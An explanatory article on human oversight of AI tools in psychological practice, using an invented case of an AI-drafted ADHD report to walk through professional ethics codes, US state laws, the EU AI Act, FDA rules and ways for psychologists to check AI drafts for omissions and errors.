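# Human oversight of AI in psychological assessment, diagnosis and treatment: the psychologist as final decision-maker

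## What AI produces in psychological work and what oversight of it means

Psychologists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to score tests, transcribe sessions, draft notes and reports, estimate risk and suggest diagnoses or treatments. Some of their clients also talk to chatbots about their mental health. Professional bodies and lawmakers in several places accept these uses on roughly the same condition, that a qualified person checks the tool's output, can change or reject it, and is responsible for the consequences. This is usually called human oversight, and it takes two main forms. In the first, called human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect. In the second, called human on the loop, the system acts by itself while people monitor it, review selected cases and can step in.

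In an invented but ordinary case, a man of 34 has trouble concentrating, and his doctor wants to know why. A psychologist interviews him and gives him an attention test and two questionnaires. She puts the scores and her typed notes into a tool built on a large language model (LLM), a model that learns from large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. A minute later she has a well-written six-page assessment report. The last page suggests a diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with a line for her signature underneath. Her notes record the man saying that he has slept about four hours a night since his father died in the spring, but the draft doesn't mention this.

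She is a human in the loop because nothing reaches the man or his doctor until she signs. It is less clear what she must do, and be able to do, for her signature to count as oversight.

### Four kinds of output

An AI output is anything an AI tool gives the psychologist or the client. Psychologists can examine some outputs much more thoroughly than others.

Scores and risk flags are the oldest kind of AI output. Many come from statistical tools, which combine fixed inputs by a tested rule, as a risk scale does. The psychologist can see the inputs and the result, and can usually look up the studies behind the rule. She sees much less when software derives a flag from free speech or writing. *Principles for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychology* (Krzywosz-Rynkiewicz and Ciepliński, 2026) describes a system that labels a teenager "low risk" because his statements contain no direct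 words about self-harm. A psychologist who knows about earlier self-harm, the family and the way this teenager talks may conclude that the label is misleading. Another example in *Principles* is a school psychologist whose app picks out pupils at risk of anxiety disorders. According to *Principles*, she can do without the code, but she should know whether anyone has studied the app in children, in which country, with what norms and with how many false positives. Without that knowledge, she can treat the flag only as a reason to look further.

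A reader cannot see what is missing from AI-drafted text (session notes, letters, reports), even though it seems the output most open to inspection because every word is on the screen. AI scribes record or transcribe a session and draft the clinical note. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) summarises reviews of these scribes in healthcare. The reviewers found omissions, statements credited to the wrong person and small inventions, and no system they evaluated was consistently free of errors. The paper is a commentary that borrows much of its evidence from medicine, so it gives no error rate for psychologists' notes. But the omissions fit the opening case, where every sentence in the draft may be true and the report still misleads because of what it lacks.

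Recommendations propose a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a next step. The psychologist sees the conclusion and often a paragraph of reasons. If the recommendation comes from an LLM, she should be careful about those reasons, because they are also generated text and may not reflect what produced the conclusion. Recommendations also tend to arrive inside drafted text. For example, a suggested ADHD diagnosis may come at the end of five well-written pages, but the quality of the writing is little evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

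The psychologist sees the least of what AI produces when it converses with clients. If her clinic supplies the chatbot, she may get transcripts or alerts, but only after the client has read the replies, so she is on the loop at best. If the client found the chatbot independently, she knows only what the client tells her. Krzywosz-Rynkiewicz and Ciepliński give the example of a mood app that takes a few brief answers, returns "high risk of depression" and steers the user to a paid consultation. A user who does not realise that no clinician was involved may mistake this for a psychological assessment.

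### How many psychologists use these tools

The most widely quoted figure comes from the American Psychological Association (APA), whose 2025 practitioner survey found that 56 percent of psychologists had used AI in their work in the past year. The year before, it was 29 percent, according to WRVO (2025), a US public radio station. Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI* reports that the sample was 1,742 licensed psychologists, all with doctorates and all treating patients, and that the share who had never used AI at work fell from 71 to 44 percent. Monthly use rose from 11 to 29 percent.

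Vaile Wright, who directs APA's Office of Health Care Innovation, told WRVO that psychologists mostly use AI for emails and homework assignments, with some using it for report writing or as a scribe. *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025), from the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, covers 528 US psychologists. Some save time on administration, 3.89 hours a week on average, while many others hold back from using AI because of ethical and privacy concerns. Among active users, 13.3 percent had entered protected health information, the identifiable patient data that US privacy law covers. The psychologist in the opening case may well belong to that group. The figure probably understates the practice somewhat, since it relies on psychologists reporting conduct that could break privacy rules.

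The best new figures for 2026 come from a Swedish survey of 1,077 licensed psychologists, interns and students, conducted in January and February and reported in *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026). Of the 990 who answered the question, 30.5 percent used generative AI at work daily or weekly, and more than a third of respondents had never used it there. The most common uses were looking things up and checking facts. Nearly half (44.6 percent) had patients or clients who used generative AI for mental health purposes, so the conversations that psychologists can see least of are already common. Respondents also rated their competence with generative AI below their general digital competence, which matters if they are to catch its mistakes. These results do not update the APA figure, because the Swedish sample includes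 students and the questions differ. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) was still quoting that figure, 56 percent, in *AI in Psychological Practice* after its April 2026 meeting.

### From printed test interpretations to Standard 9.09

Computers were writing test interpretations for psychologists to sign long before language models existed. In the early 1960s, the Mayo Clinic began using a computer to process the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long true-or-false personality questionnaire. The program printed prewritten statements that matched a patient's scores. Within a few years, commercial services were selling narrative reports to clinicians who mailed in their patients' answer sheets. These programs followed fixed rules, so the same scores always produced the same sentences, whereas a language model may produce a different report when run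 again on the same notes. The clinician's position has changed less. Clinicians still receive fluent paragraphs about a patient, generated without any contact with that patient, and must decide what to do with them.

Standard 9.09 of APA's ethics code covers test scoring and interpretation services, and is quoted here from *Standard 9* (2014), a copy of the code's assessment chapter. Psychologists who offer such services to colleagues must accurately describe the purpose, norms, validity and reliability of their procedures. Psychologists who choose a service, "including automated services", must base the choice on evidence that the program is valid. They also "retain responsibility for the appropriate application, interpretation and use of assessment instruments", whether they score and interpret the tests themselves or use an automated service.

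The duty to choose a tool based on evidence applies before the psychologist reads the ADHD draft. She needs some reason to think that the tool interprets this attention test correctly, and she may struggle to find one for a general-purpose LLM. The standard is about assessment instruments, so it applies to her report where the report interprets test scores, but its wording does not obviously cover a session note or a chatbot's reply.

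The standard remains in force. The current code, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), dates from 2002 and was amended in 2010 and 2016. A task force has written a replacement. The first public version, APA's draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), drew thousands of comments before the comment period closed in March 2025, according to the International Association of Applied Psychology (IAAP). The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) told its members to expect the task force to finish its review in late 2025 or early 2026, followed by a new draft and another comment period. The revision was still a draft in August 2026. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme page for that month's convention, lists a session in which task force members were to discuss the "current draft".

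### Principle 6: the psychologist as final decision-maker

While APA revises its code, the Global Psychology Alliance, a network of psychological organisations that APA set up, has stated the idea of oversight more directly in ten principles issued in 2026. The sixth principle in *Top 10 Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Psychology*, by Clinton, Elgier and colleagues, is about human oversight. It says that psychologists who use AI "must have sufficient expertise and discretion" to oversee the results properly, and that oversight "ensures that the psychologist is the final decision maker". The principle covers schools, organisations and research as well as clinics. Other professional guidance and the laws make related demands in different terms.

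The first of the three duties in Principle 6 is to monitor outputs for plausibility, relevance and unintended consequences. To judge plausibility, the psychologist compares the ADHD suggestion with what she knows of the man and of the disorder. ADHD starts in childhood, while grief and four hours of sleep can impair anyone's concentration, so she would want to know what he was like at school. To judge relevance, she checks the suggestion against the doctor's question, which was what is causing the man's trouble, not whether he meets a list of criteria. An unintended consequence might be a prescription for stimulants, or a label in his medical record that later clinicians take as settled.

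The second duty is to intervene when a recommendation conflicts with professional judgment, ethical standards or context. Krzywosz-Rynkiewicz and Ciepliński interpret this as "both the right and the duty to question, correct, or reject" a result. In the opening case, the psychologist could strike out the diagnosis or postpone the report until she has spoken to the man again.

The third is to remain accountable for interpreting the output, setting it in context and acting on it. Clinton and colleagues extend this to outputs such as invented content in automated notes, analyses of a client's tone of voice, and flags for relapse or suicidal thoughts. They also hold, under Principle 4, that developers, institutions and other parties share accountability.

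Their stated reason for all this is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Van Zyl distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as the psychologist would if she signed the ADHD diagnosis when her own notes included the remark about sleep. In an error of omission, she fails to do something, such as ask about the bereavement, because the tool did not prompt her.

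Clinton and colleagues call their work conceptual and normative. They derived the ten principles from a thematic analysis of 20 survey responses from different regions, so the document is decent evidence of what psychologists' organisations can agree on, but it does not show that oversight works. Krzywosz-Rynkiewicz and Ciepliński, who admire the document, point out that it sets no minimum criteria for validating a tool, no standard for documenting AI use and no procedure for handling errors. A psychologist could not tell from Principle 6 whether ten minutes is enough time to review an AI draft.

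### Why a signature does not meet these duties

A signature records that someone has accepted responsibility, but not whether she could have noticed an error or acted on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), by a team from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology, gives the most useful account of what that requires. Its premise is that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), she knows about the risk and the action (epistemic access), she is able to carry the action out (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions). She is effective if, and only if, she meets all four conditions.

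Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the outcome. Formally, the psychologist has considerable causal power, because she can rewrite the report or discard it. For a tool that ranks university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider, and her case looks similar. But they warn about "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to change anything. If the clinic's software has already sent the provisional diagnosis to the doctor, or if her employer treats the draft as final unless she objects by five o'clock, her power to edit is only partly real. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had such a choice. The experiment involved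 a drone rather than clinical reports and measured only what people felt, but it suggests that lacking a meaningful choice weakens the overseer's sense of having a part in the outcome.

To have epistemic access, the overseer needs enough knowledge of her situation, though not perfect knowledge, to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it. In the opening case she needs the raw scores, her notes, some idea of what the tool did with them and a working knowledge of ADHD. She has most of this, so an assessment she carried out herself is a fairly favourable case for oversight. A supervisor who signs the same report without having met the man is much worse off. Even the psychologist who did the interview can lose some of her advantage by reading the draft first. Sterz and colleagues describe how an initial output anchors people's judgement and makes them selectively notice information that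 agrees with it. After reading five pages about inattention, she may see the remark about sleep as one more symptom.

Sterz and colleagues cite a general objection from critics of human oversight. Developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and those same experts then have to catch the systems' mistakes. I think...

Even professionals can lack self-control in the sense used by Sterz and colleagues, which is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. This takes attention, which is hard to sustain when the overseer is exhausted or the task is dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander, as with the sixth draft on a Friday afternoon. A good tool makes it harder still. If the first forty drafts were fine, it is rational to spend attention elsewhere, and the habit persists when the forty-first arrives. Psychologists who study automation call this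 "learned carelessness".

Last, the overseer must intend to reduce risk to the client while giving other interests their due. Bad faith is rare, and the more common problem is role conflict, which Sterz and colleagues say arises when people oversee a system they also use for their own decisions. Nearly every psychologist with an AI tool is in this position. She adopted the tool to save time, and checking its output thoroughly uses up the time it saved. Accountability can also encourage her to accept the output if she must write a justification only when she departs from it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, concedes that designers cannot stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work might make the right intentions more likely.

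Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also claim that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, which complicates calling the psychologist the "final decision maker". On this account, a psychologist whose clinic gives her three minutes per report and no view of the test scores would not be morally responsible, or not fully, for an error she missed, although she is still responsible under Standard 9.09. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying their definition to law, and who answers for such an error is a separate dispute. Still, an employer can make a psychologist accountable and may never provide the conditions that would make this fair.

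Licensing boards will face the problem when they receive complaints. ASPPB, the association of the US and Canadian boards, acknowledges that there is little consensus on how clinicians should verify AI outputs, but it suggests that investigators ask whether the practitioner critically evaluated the output and whether there is evidence of independent clinical judgment. If the psychologist signs the ADHD report as it stands, her signature will not help her answer either question.

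## What professional codes and laws require of the psychologist

Principle 6 calls the psychologist the final decision-maker but gives no instructions for handling a particular draft. National guidance and state laws are more concrete. Depending on where she practises, she may have to review an AI output, approve it before it takes effect, be present while the AI talks to the client, disclose that she uses AI, or avoid using AI for certain tasks.

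The rules and guidance that would apply to the ADHD report vary widely. In New Zealand, the psychologist could use the AI draft as long as she reviewed it and took responsibility for it. In Colorado, she would have to approve any treatment recommendation in it. In Nevada, asking software for a diagnosis would probably break the law. A UK educational psychologist who follows her professional association's advice would not ask AI to explain a client's difficulties. Much of the disagreement is about whether checking AI's reasoning is as good as doing the reasoning oneself.

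### Guidance that lets AI support clinical reasoning

In June 2025, APA issued ethical guidance on AI for psychologists who provide health services. It is meant for those "who want to ethically integrate AI", as quoted in Currier's *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology* (2025), so APA assumes that they will use it. Its main demands, according to Videra Health's *Navigating the APA's AI Ethical Guidance* (2025), are to be transparent with clients, guard against bias, protect data, validate tools, maintain human oversight and understand one's legal responsibilities. Videra sells AI tools to clinicians and has an interest in a permissive reading, but its list matches what other bodies ask for. Gleason, in *Applying APA's Ethical Guidance for AI Use*, considers the guidance a useful starting point, particularly for solo practice, and asks how psychologists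 in other settings should apply it. In a hospital, for instance, someone else may have chosen the tool and decided how long the psychologist has to check it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2025) of the New Zealand Psychologists Board, the profession's regulator, recommend that psychologists always review a tool's output, because it may be biased or wrong. Psychologists should also judge the tool as they would a psychological test, by its purpose, accuracy, data handling and fairness to different groups. They don't need to be experts in the technology, but if a client complains, not knowing how the tool used the client's data is not a defence. The guidelines are recommendations, though a disciplinary body may use them when it evaluates a psychologist's competence.

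The Board notes that psychologists already draw on remembered lectures, current reading and conversations with supervisors without disclosing each of these to the client. It treats AI used as "an adjunct to the psychologist's reasoning" the same way, so the psychologist may not have to mention it when she obtains consent. She must mention it if the tool becomes her main method of reasoning, or if she follows its advice automatically with little input of her own. The Board compares a client who is not told in these cases to a patient who consents to one surgeon and wakes to learn that another operated. It also advises against delegating a psychological service entirely to AI, because a person who engages a psychologist expects a human to lead the work.

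On this view, the same software can be an adjunct or a substitute, depending on how the psychologist uses it. In the opening case, it is an adjunct if she reaches her own conclusion before comparing it with the draft, but a substitute if she just reads the draft and signs. The man should be told beforehand if it will be a substitute, but she obtains his consent at the start, when she may not yet know how closely she will review the draft. The Board partly avoids this problem by suggesting that, while AI is still new in health care, psychologists may be wise to mention it every time.

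The Australian Psychological Society's *Using AI in psychological practice* is a public summary of guidelines that only members can read. It requires psychologists to get written consent before using AI that involves client data, influences a clinical decision or contributes to the record. Consent must name the specific tool, since an AI scribe carries different risks from a digital mood diary. The society also says that efficiency alone is not a sufficient reason to use AI, and that the tool should improve outcomes for clients or at least not make them worse.

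The Australian Psychological Society says that AI must not substitute for decision-making, formulation or clinical judgment. This leaves room for AI that supports a formulation without replacing it, but psychologists would have to work out for themselves where support becomes replacement. Gemma Sharp, the lead expert on the guidelines, is uneasy about AI scribes that now suggest next steps for a client, because clinicians may rely on the suggestions when they are tired or short of time.

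A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy in the United States came to much the same view. Its members wrote four sections separately, drawing on different literatures, and agreed that AI can augment psychological work but cannot replace human judgment or accountability. The society notes that this is not APA policy.

### The case against using AI to formulate

In *AI in Educational Psychology* (July 2026), the Association of Educational Psychologists tells UK members that they "should not use generative AI to carry out cognitive work including formulating and hypothesising". Formulating means developing a working explanation of how a person's difficulties arose and what keeps them going. Members also should not use generative AI for value-based decisions, and only the psychologist should consider questions of safeguarding and risk. They may use AI for administrative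 work such as taking notes or proofreading if they check the result and do not share AI content directly.

The association bases this on the standards of the Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates practitioner psychologists in the UK. Standard 4 requires psychologists to "practise as an autonomous professional, exercising their own professional judgement". The association reasons that if software produces the hypothesis, the judgment is no longer the psychologist's own.

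This inference is open to challenge. A psychologist who considers a colleague's hypothesis and rejects it has exercised her own judgment, and it isn't obvious why a hypothesis from an LLM should be different. The argument for the ban also depends on the premise that seeing the LLM's suggestion changes what she then notices and thinks. The anchoring that Sterz and colleagues describe would be such an effect, but the association cites no evidence for it.

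The New Zealand analogy also has a weakness. Unlike a lecture remembered from training, an LLM's hypothesis is about this particular child. It is also fluent, and the psychologist may read it before she has formed a view. A supervisor's suggestion can be just as specific, but she can ask him why he thinks so, and his answer will usually have some connection to his reasons, while an LLM's explanation may have much less connection to how it produced the hypothesis.

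The Association of Educational Psychologists is also a trade union and wants to protect jobs and working conditions. It asks that AI not become a reason to raise caseloads or cut the time for reflection. This request is directly relevant to oversight, because a psychologist with more reports and less time for each will check them less well. Employers may still see the request as a bargaining position.

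Members may find the ban hard to follow, because an LLM asked only to tidy a member's notes can easily return a hypothesis as well. The member would then have to ignore something she has already read.

The UK profession does not agree on a general ban. An article from the British Psychological Society's *AI and the work of psychologists* warns against using public chatbots for diagnosis or consequential decisions, noting that the chatbots' own terms exclude these uses. It adds that some tools have passed rigorous medical-device testing in the UK and been approved for initial screening and assessment. The article thus bases permission on the evidence for the tool, while the association bases it on the kind of thinking involved.

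### Colorado's HB 26-1195, step by step

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026), or HB 26-1195, took effect on August 12, 2026. Gretchen Rydin, the law's sponsor and a practising therapist, describes its main purpose as "making sure that therapy stays between humans" in KUNC's *As artificial intelligence enters Colorado's medical system, state lawmakers propose some guardrails* (2026). The House passed the final version 64 to 0 and the Senate passed it 33 to 2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026).

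The act permits two kinds of help. Administrative support covers scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. Supplementary support covers therapy notes and other client records, analysis of a client's progress, referral lists, and the collection of information such as intake questionnaires and mood ratings. For both, the psychologist must maintain "responsibility for reviewing any outputs". Read literally, this includes every automated appointment reminder. A clinic might argue that the psychologist can keep this responsibility without reading each reminder. The wording allows that argument, but it would also allow the same argument for therapy notes.

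Before using an AI system to record or transcribe a session, the psychologist must tell the client in writing that she will use AI and why, and get the client's written consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. A client who refuses or later withdraws consent keeps his right to treatment. The psychologist needs this consent only once, unless the purpose or manner of use materially changes.

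AI may generate treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations only if the psychologist both reviews and approves them. The act is less clear about diagnosis. It bars professionals from using AI for diagnosis unless they comply with its rules on treatment plans and therapeutic communication, but neither rule mentions diagnosis. A licensing board would probably expect the psychologist to approve an AI-suggested diagnosis too, since it would be odd to require approval for the treatment plan but not for the diagnosis behind it.

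Colorado's strictest rule concerns conversation with clients. AI may take part in therapeutic communication only if the professional, the client and the AI system interact in real time. The law defines therapeutic communication broadly enough to include reassurance and emotional support in response to distress, and reviewing an interaction afterwards does not make it "synchronous". Colorado therefore accepts a human in the loop for treatment plans but does not allow human-on-the-loop oversight of therapy. A psychologist cannot, for example, let a chatbot counsel her clients overnight and read the transcripts in the morning.

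At first contact, the psychologist must also give each client written information about the act's prohibitions. Licensing boards can discipline professionals who break the rules. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026) advise providers to sort their tools into administrative support, supplementary support and therapeutic communication, and to examine most closely those that involve diagnosis, treatment planning or direct contact with clients.

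The act's exceptions may weaken these requirements. The act does not apply to professionals who use or recommend wellness tools that neither diagnose nor treat disorders and that carry a clear disclaimer that they are no substitute for clinical care. These tools include ones for meditation, journaling, safety planning and "therapeutic session summaries". Therapy notes count as supplementary support, which a psychologist must review, but software that summarises sessions might be exempt if it carries the disclaimer. The list also, surprisingly, groups breathing exercises with safety planning, in which a client at risk of suicide works out what to do in a crisis. Legislators probably had consumer apps in mind, but the exception also covers tools that professionals use themselves.

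### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

Colorado took much of its structure from the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 1, 2025. Both states use the same categories of support and require professionals to review and approve treatment plans. Unlike Colorado, Illinois bans AI from therapeutic communication with clients even when the professional is present, and forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states".

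Reviewing the AI's output does not excuse a breach of that last rule. For example, the tool in the first section labels a teenager "low risk" based on what he says. If it infers a mental state, an Illinois psychologist may not use it, even if she checks every label against what she knows about him. The act does not define "mental states", so she can't be sure whether the rule also covers software that estimates depression from questionnaire answers. Colorado's legislators considered a similar ban (Denver7, *Colorado lawmakers look to limit artificial intelligence use in licensed therapy*) but left it out of the final act.

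The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 1, 2025, prohibits providers from using AI in connection with mental health care they give directly to patients. It makes an exception for administrative support, which includes scheduling, billing, managing records, and organising or tracking session files and notes. Providers must "independently review the accuracy" of anything that AI compiles, summarises, analyses or generates for billing or session notes.

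The list of administrative tasks is open-ended, and providers already read it broadly. *AI regulation in Nevada*, by the social workers' association NASW Nevada, counts "research or idea generation" as administrative, though the statute lists neither. Asking an LLM for ideas about what is wrong with a client is hardly administration, and a psychologist would be unwise to rely on this reading.

Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health work of a school psychologist. School psychologists may still use AI under a policy that the state's Department of Education must write. The policy must include a way for the department to examine whether the tools are accurate and effective. This is useful because it gives part of the checking to a body with more resources than a single psychologist.

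| | Colorado | Illinois | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session notes | Yes, with responsibility for review | Yes, with full responsibility for outputs | Yes, for organising and managing notes, with independent review of accuracy |
| Treatment recommendations | Yes, after review and approval | Yes, after review and approval | Not among the listed uses |
| AI in therapeutic conversation | Only with the professional taking part in real time | No | No |
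| Detecting emotions or mental states | No specific rule | No | Not among the listed uses |
| Consent to AI recording or transcription | Written | Written | No specific rule |
| Sanction for the professional | Discipline by the licensing board | Up to $10,000 per violation | Discipline by the licensing board |

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, regulates suppliers of mental health chatbots rather than psychologists. It covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those a client would have with a therapist. Suppliers must make the chatbot disclose clearly that it is "an artificial intelligence technology and not a human" (quoted in Counsel Stack's *Disclosure requirements*, 2026), and they face limits on advertising and on sharing users' data. According to AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025),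 a supplier that keeps a detailed compliance policy gains a defence against some claims. The law therefore allows people in Utah to use a mental health chatbot with no clinician involved, as long as they know it is an AI.

Psychologists in Utah have a guidance letter rather than a statute. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) advises them to review AI text thoroughly before it enters a record, to keep "reasonable doubt" about diagnoses and treatments that AI proposes, and to decide how often to monitor a tool based on its risk. Under the same guidance, therapists who recommend a chatbot to a patient should monitor the conversations regularly and plan for emergencies and breakdowns. Colorado would forbid this use of a chatbot if the conversations amounted to therapy.

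More states have passed laws since. According to a comparison in the National Law Review, Maine's law is similar to Colorado's and permits AI recommendations once the clinician has reviewed and approved them. Rhode Island, with limited exceptions, prohibits therapists from using AI to "determine therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans". A psychologist licensed in several states may have to follow the strictest rule that applies, or keep track of where each client lives.

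### California and the "clinician bottleneck"

California's legislature passed its own version, SB 903, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. The bill would have banned companies from offering psychotherapy through AI chatbots and required a licensed professional to review and approve any therapeutic decision by AI. Providers would have needed the patient's permission before using AI to record sessions or to triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and from whom.

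The main objection concerned triage and screening. Robert Boykin of TechNet, which represents technology companies, argued in a statement carried by WTOP that the bill "puts a clinician bottleneck in front of the intake and screening tools". He said that every county in California has too few behavioural health workers and that these tools help patients reach care sooner. If a clinician must approve each screening result, patients wait twice, first for the approval and then for the appointment.

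Supporters included associations of psychologists, therapists and counsellors, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. Le Ondra Clark Harvey, head of the California Behavioral Health Association, told lawmakers that automated systems can give inaccurate information or mishandle a crisis. Benjamin Eichert, the union's director of public policy, responded to the point about intake by saying that providers have adopted AI fastest in triage and screening, and have done so without guardrails.

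The union had already complained to state regulators about a screening tool at Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and provider. Patients answer multiple-choice questions and immediately receive a recommendation for care. The union argues that a clinician is unlikely to have reviewed the recommendation that quickly. Kaiser told CalMatters, the news organisation that first published the story, that the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions ...". The regulators are investigating.

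Both sides have a point, and neither offered figures in this exchange. Review takes clinicians' time, and a person with mild anxiety may lose more from the delay than he gains from the review. But mistakes are hardest to notice in screening. If a tool wrongly sends someone away, no psychologist may ever see him, whereas someone it wrongly refers will meet a clinician who can correct the error. A rule might reasonably require approval when the tool recommends less care and let referrals through automatically. As its critics described it, SB 903 did not make this distinction.

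Newsom sided with the critics. In his veto message, which the National Law Review quotes, he objected that the bill would limit clinicians' use of tools, including by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". He invited a narrower bill. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, says he will reintroduce it in the session that opens on December 7, 2026.

California's AB 1979 takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the National Law Review's summary, the law, with a few exceptions, bars health facilities from letting AI do a licensed professional's work "independently". It binds the facility and does not require a clinician to approve each output. Its effect will depend heavily on how "independently" is interpreted. A facility could argue that its AI does not act independently because a clinician formally approves the screening results, even if that clinician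 approves two hundred in an hour.

### Duties on the maker: the EU AI Act and the FDA test

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A clinic that gave its psychologist no power to reject the system's report would therefore have trouble complying. These requirements are closer to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out than the American state laws are.

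These duties apply only if the tool counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which can happen in two ways. First, the Act treats a tool as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment decisions is usually a medical device. Second, the tool may have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include recruitment, decisions about the level of education a person can access, emergency patient triage, and emotion recognition from biometric data such as the face or voice. An occupational psychologist's AI selection test would probably qualify, as would a tool that helps to decide a child's school placement. A listed system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people.

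An AI scribe that only drafts notes probably falls outside both routes. The ADHD report might too, if a general-purpose LLM produced it, because the classification depends largely on the purpose the maker declares. The psychologist would then be using a tool for diagnosis that nobody had designed to be overseen in that use.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

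The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software to regulate based partly on whether a professional can review the software's recommendations. Under a 2016 amendment to federal law, software that supports a health professional's decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record, and its function must be to support a professional or give her recommendations. Finally, it must enable her to independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about an individual patient.

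The FDA explains the last condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The agency expects developers to describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how its logic works and how they validated it. It doubts that professionals can review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is urgent. The exemption covers only tools for professionals, not software that advises clients directly.

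If a tool passes this test, its developer does not need FDA clearance, and the professional's ability to review the basis for its recommendations replaces a regulator's examination. This is reasonable for a risk scale with visible inputs and a published rule, but harder to defend for an LLM. A developer can easily make the model print reasons beside its ADHD suggestion, but those reasons are also generated text, so the psychologist could review them carefully without reviewing the actual basis for the suggestion. A tool can also pass even if most users never review the basis, because the test requires only that the software make review possible.

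### How much review is enough

Legislators in Colorado and Illinois did not define "review" or "approval", although Colorado's definition of consent is detailed enough to exclude agreement by hovering over a web page. A psychologist who skims the six-page report in two minutes and accepts it could therefore say that she has reviewed and approved it. Nevada's requirement to "independently review the accuracy" is more demanding, but she cannot tell from the statute whether she must rescore the tests, return to the recording, or only read the text without further help from AI.

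Related questions also remain open. Colorado's duty covers "any outputs", which seems to rule out checking only a sample, while Utah's guidance lets monitoring vary with risk. None of the three state acts requires the reviewer to have met the client or to have the test scores at hand. New Zealand psychologists must judge for themselves when their input is so "limited" that the client should have known about the AI.

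Some regulators prefer not to set detailed rules for AI. In ASPPB's *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, the psychologist Ian Nicholson argues that technology changes faster than formal rules, so regulators may have to rely on broad professional standards. His colleague Alex Siegel says many licensing boards have told him that they fear having to write AI rules without the knowledge to do it, and would rather another government body wrote them. ASPPB lists what counts as sufficient review as a question regulators still have to consider.

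Nicholson's argument is convincing for rules about particular products but weaker for rules about review, because some review steps hardly depend on the technology. Comparing a draft with the notes behind it was sensible when computers printed personality reports in the 1960s, and it will still be sensible when the current models are obsolete. A board could require this check without knowing how an LLM works.

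Without such a requirement, the psychologist in the opening case could satisfy most of these rules and still send out a misleading report. Even Nevada's test might not prevent this, because it concerns the accuracy of what the software generated, and every sentence in her draft may be accurate. She will find what the man said about his father's death and his four hours of sleep only if she goes back to her notes.

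## How to check an AI output for errors

Suppose the psychologist does go back to her notes, and the draft has other errors besides the missing remark about sleep. She can look for them in two ways. In a plausibility check, she judges whether the draft makes sense given what she knows about the man and about ADHD. In a source check, she compares the draft with the material it came from: the test printout, the two questionnaires and her typed notes. Each check catches errors that the other misses, and both miss errors that only become visible across many cases.

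### Three errors in one report

The attention test measures omission errors, which are targets that a person fails to respond to. The man's T score is 55. T scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and higher scores on this test mean more errors, so he did slightly worse than average, making more errors than about 69% of people his age. On an ADHD questionnaire, he reports six of the nine symptoms of inattention over the past six months. On the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, he scores 14, which is in the moderate range. Her notes cover his work, his sleep and his father's death, but not his childhood, because she ran out of time and meant to ask about it at the next appointment.

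The draft contains a misread score (omission errors "markedly elevated" at T = 69), an invented detail (teachers found him restless and easily distracted from his first years at school) and an ADHD diagnosis that the data do not support.

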